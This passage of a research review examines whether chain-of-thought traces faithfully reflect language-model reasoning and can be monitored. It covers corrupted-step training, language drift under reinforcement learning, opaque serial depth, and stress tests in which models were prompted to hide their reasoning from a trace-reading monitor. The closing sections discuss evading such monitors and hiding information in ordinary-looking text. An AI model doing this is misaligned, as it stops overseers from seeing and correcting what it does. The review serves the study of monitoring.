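| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 19.4% | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.5% | 8.2% | 39.1% | 37.7% |

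Qwen2.5-3B could already solve most of the problems before training, so its final accuracy greatly overstates what it learned from damaged solutions. Correct solutions raised its accuracy by 14.8 points, and the noise removed 3.5 of them. Llama2-7B lost only 1.5 of the 36.6 points it gained. Prior ability explains that result less well, because the model scored only 2.5% before training, unless that score mainly reflects trouble with the answer format. Both models were much less accurate when trained on answers alone than when trained on damaged solutions, so a model can tolerate noise in the written steps and still strongly need them.

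### Traces that reinforcement learning selects

Lee and colleagues imposed random carries on NanoGPT, and training rewarded the model for predicting them although they had nothing to do with the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces. If only the final answer earns a reward, training raises

P(*a* | *q*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *q*) P(*a* | *q*, *s*),

where *a* is the correct answer and the sum covers every trace *s* the model could write for the question *q*. A trace becomes more probable if the correct answer is more likely after it than after other traces. When a model needs its trace, this favours traces that contain something useful. When it answers equally well after any trace, the reward gives no reason to prefer one to another.

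Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether the content of such traces affects the model's answer. They trained three small pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. For 128 problems, they measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer, first after its own trace and then after five traces it had written for other problems. The swapped traces were of similar length, so the amount of extra computation was about the same.

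The probability fell by roughly 0.9 in the Qwen models, 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama models and 0.3 to 0.5 in the Gemma models. These models' traces therefore do more than provide room for computation.

The drop does not show that the models worked through their steps. The last line of a GSM8K trace usually states the result, so a model that only copied the last number would also show a drop. A swapped trace may also mislead a model that could have solved the problem without one. Counting how often the model gave the other problem's answer would help distinguish copying from disruption, but Sullivan and Koller report only the fall in the original answer's probability.

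The models also had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the Llama models solved 23% of the validation problems, the Gemma models 12% and the Qwen models 79%. Large reasoning models write much longer traces for much harder problems, and this test provides little evidence about individual steps in those traces.

Sullivan and Koller also had other models read part of each trace, without the question, and guess the answer it was leading to. Traces from the Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on written solutions. The Qwen models, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning called the $100 the cost of the dog, but the numbers in its trace were right and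 it reached the correct price, $70.

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding a model only for its answers puts no upper limit on how far its text can drift from human language, whereas fine-tuning on fixed examples does. They measure drift by a Kullback–Leibler divergence that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might write. A model that always wrote the same clear solution to a problem would therefore have infinite drift, so the theorem doesn't imply that traces will become unreadable.

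### How much a model can compute without writing

NanoGPT can learn to add three-digit numbers without written steps because the calculation is short. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to estimate when a calculation becomes too long to do without written steps.

They describe the network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run side by side don't add depth, so adding four numbers has depth 2: one adds two pairs and then the two totals. The depth of a function *f* is

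Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (the longest path in *C*).

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size, because a giant table with an answer for every possible input would otherwise make almost any calculation look shallow.

Someone then has to mark which points in the computation people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. The **opaque serial depth** is the greatest depth of computation between one set of marked points and the next. Writing more tokens lets the model do longer calculations but hardly changes this depth, because each new token starts from text people can see.

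Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an opaque serial depth of at most 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These figures limit how many operations the models can perform in sequence between tokens. The true limits may be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. The models also may not have learned to use that depth, and a single step of reasoning may take many elementary operations.

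Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each internal state, S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. With NanoGPT's six layers, 384 values and texts of up to 1,024 characters, this gives 6 × (36 + 10 + 17) = 378. Adding two three-digit numbers takes at most six elementary operations in a row, two for each column: one completes the column's total and the other extracts the carry or digit. Much of the network's depth goes into large sums needed to find and combine information, so it can't do 378 useful steps of arithmetic. Still, three-digit addition is far below any limit that would force the model to write.

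A long calculation in which each result depends on the last can exceed what a transformer can do without written tokens. Li and colleagues proved that written tokens make such calculations possible, and iGSM accuracy without useful traces fell towards guessing as the number of operations grew. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) tested small models trained with written steps and found no clear causal link between particular trace tokens and the answer on comparison and sorting. It did find a strong link on a task that required two lookups in sequence, which the model without written steps failed to learn.

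The bound depends on the architecture. Some proposed models feed their internal states back in instead of writing words. If people can't interpret those states, feeding them back a thousand times multiplies the opaque depth by about a thousand. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no openly available model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000, and that this depth has grown slowly.

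Visible tokens may not help if information can bypass them. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a design that runs each token through the same layers several times and reuses a limited number of memory slots, so the first pass over one token can read the result of a late pass over the previous token. The calculation can then grow longer with every token, even if the tokens are filler. This is impossible in the standard transformers that Pfau and colleagues trained on dots.

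A model given more room for hidden calculation may not use it. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) tested models that process images and text and produce intermediate tokens before answering. When those tokens were continuous (lists of numbers instead of words), replacing them with random values or zeros lowered accuracy only modestly. Ordinary discrete tokens, however, could carry information that the answer depended on.

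Opaque serial depth also doesn't measure whether a trace is understandable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as interpretable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, so that developers can calculate the depth before training. They report that the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have made the traces harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

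### Steps without an answer key

In an addition problem, the digits determine each carry, so an experimenter can check whether a carry is correct and calculate how many random carries will be right by chance. No such rule determines the correct steps in ordinary language. For example, one of Sullivan and Koller's Llama models has to subtract 2 from 25 and writes "2 − 25 = 23". The equation is false but the value is right, so whether the step counts as correct depends on which of the two one checks.

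The amount of information a corruption removes is also harder to determine. Suppose a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. A solution calculates 36 / 2 = 18 and then 36 + 18 = 54. Changing the first 18 to 20 makes that step wrong, but the next step still contains the correct number. Liang and colleagues changed or deleted only one step in each selected GSM8K solution, so many of their damaged solutions may still have contained the correct value in another step.

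Swapping the whole trace removes these copies but also changes the names, the topic and the final number. Replacing the words at random would test the effect of unreadable text more than the effect of wrong reasoning. No single corruption of a written solution corresponds to replacing a carry with a random one.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that DeepSeek R1 can write pages of text for a small planning problem, and that most evaluations check only the final answer. A program can check traces reliably when a model imitates a known algorithm in a fixed format, as in the maze experiments. The studies with the clearest definition of a wrong step therefore use traces that look least like those of large reasoning models.

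Without checking each step, researchers can test whether a reader can learn something from the trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests in which researchers add something to some of the prompts and ask a reader to tell from the trace whether it was there. The researchers know the right answer because they made the change. If the reader could tell, that would show that the trace contains usable information about the model's behaviour, even if some of its steps are wrong.

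### The dispute over reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve answers but object to treating them as a reliable record of the model's reasoning. They argue that a trace may sound like human reasoning because the training data contained such text, and that any match with the model's internal computation may be a coincidence. They speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely without necessarily meaning anything to a person.

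Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to accept wrong answers when shown reasoning traces, or summaries of them, than when shown the answer alone. They recommend checking the solution itself and advise against relying on traces to monitor AI systems in safety-critical work.

In the corrupted-step experiments, NanoGPT learned to add while writing random labels, and small maze models found paths while writing searches of other mazes. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the steps before it are correct. Reinforcement learning did not remove this problem in the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues.

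These experiments don't show that models trained on correct traces ignore them, and Wang and colleagues' small models, which were trained without noise, did not ignore theirs. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze results as evidence that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. But training the larger, pretrained Qwen3-8B on swapped traces gave no advantage over training it on plans alone.

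Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that no theory causally connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution. Li and colleagues' proof describes one such connection, but only as a possibility. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiments provide direct evidence that a trained model uses intermediate results in simple lookups.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), another argument against relying on traces is that removing half of the steps barely lowers a model's performance. But the model may have needed the removed steps to write the ones that remained.

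The case for reading traces is strongest when a model can't do the task without writing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2025 stress tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, which used tasks that a model did well only if it wrote a trace. The researchers looked for prompts that would let the model do the task while hiding what it was doing from a monitor, another model that reads the trace. The models struggled to do both, which suggests that the traces contained information an outside reader could use.

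Corrupted-step training supports part of this case, since correct traces made a large difference on long iGSM problems. But even if a model needs its trace, people may not be able to read it. The model could store an intermediate result under a misleading name, as the Llama model did with the price of grooming, or in a code that only it can use.

Levy and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that the reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps toward it. But they deny that the tokens faithfully explain the computation, because much of it happens inside the network between one token and the next. On this view, a monitor could find useful information in a trace even if it couldn't reconstruct everything the model did.

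A model that fails to evade a monitor when prompted to in the stress tests might succeed after training that rewards evasion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do this.
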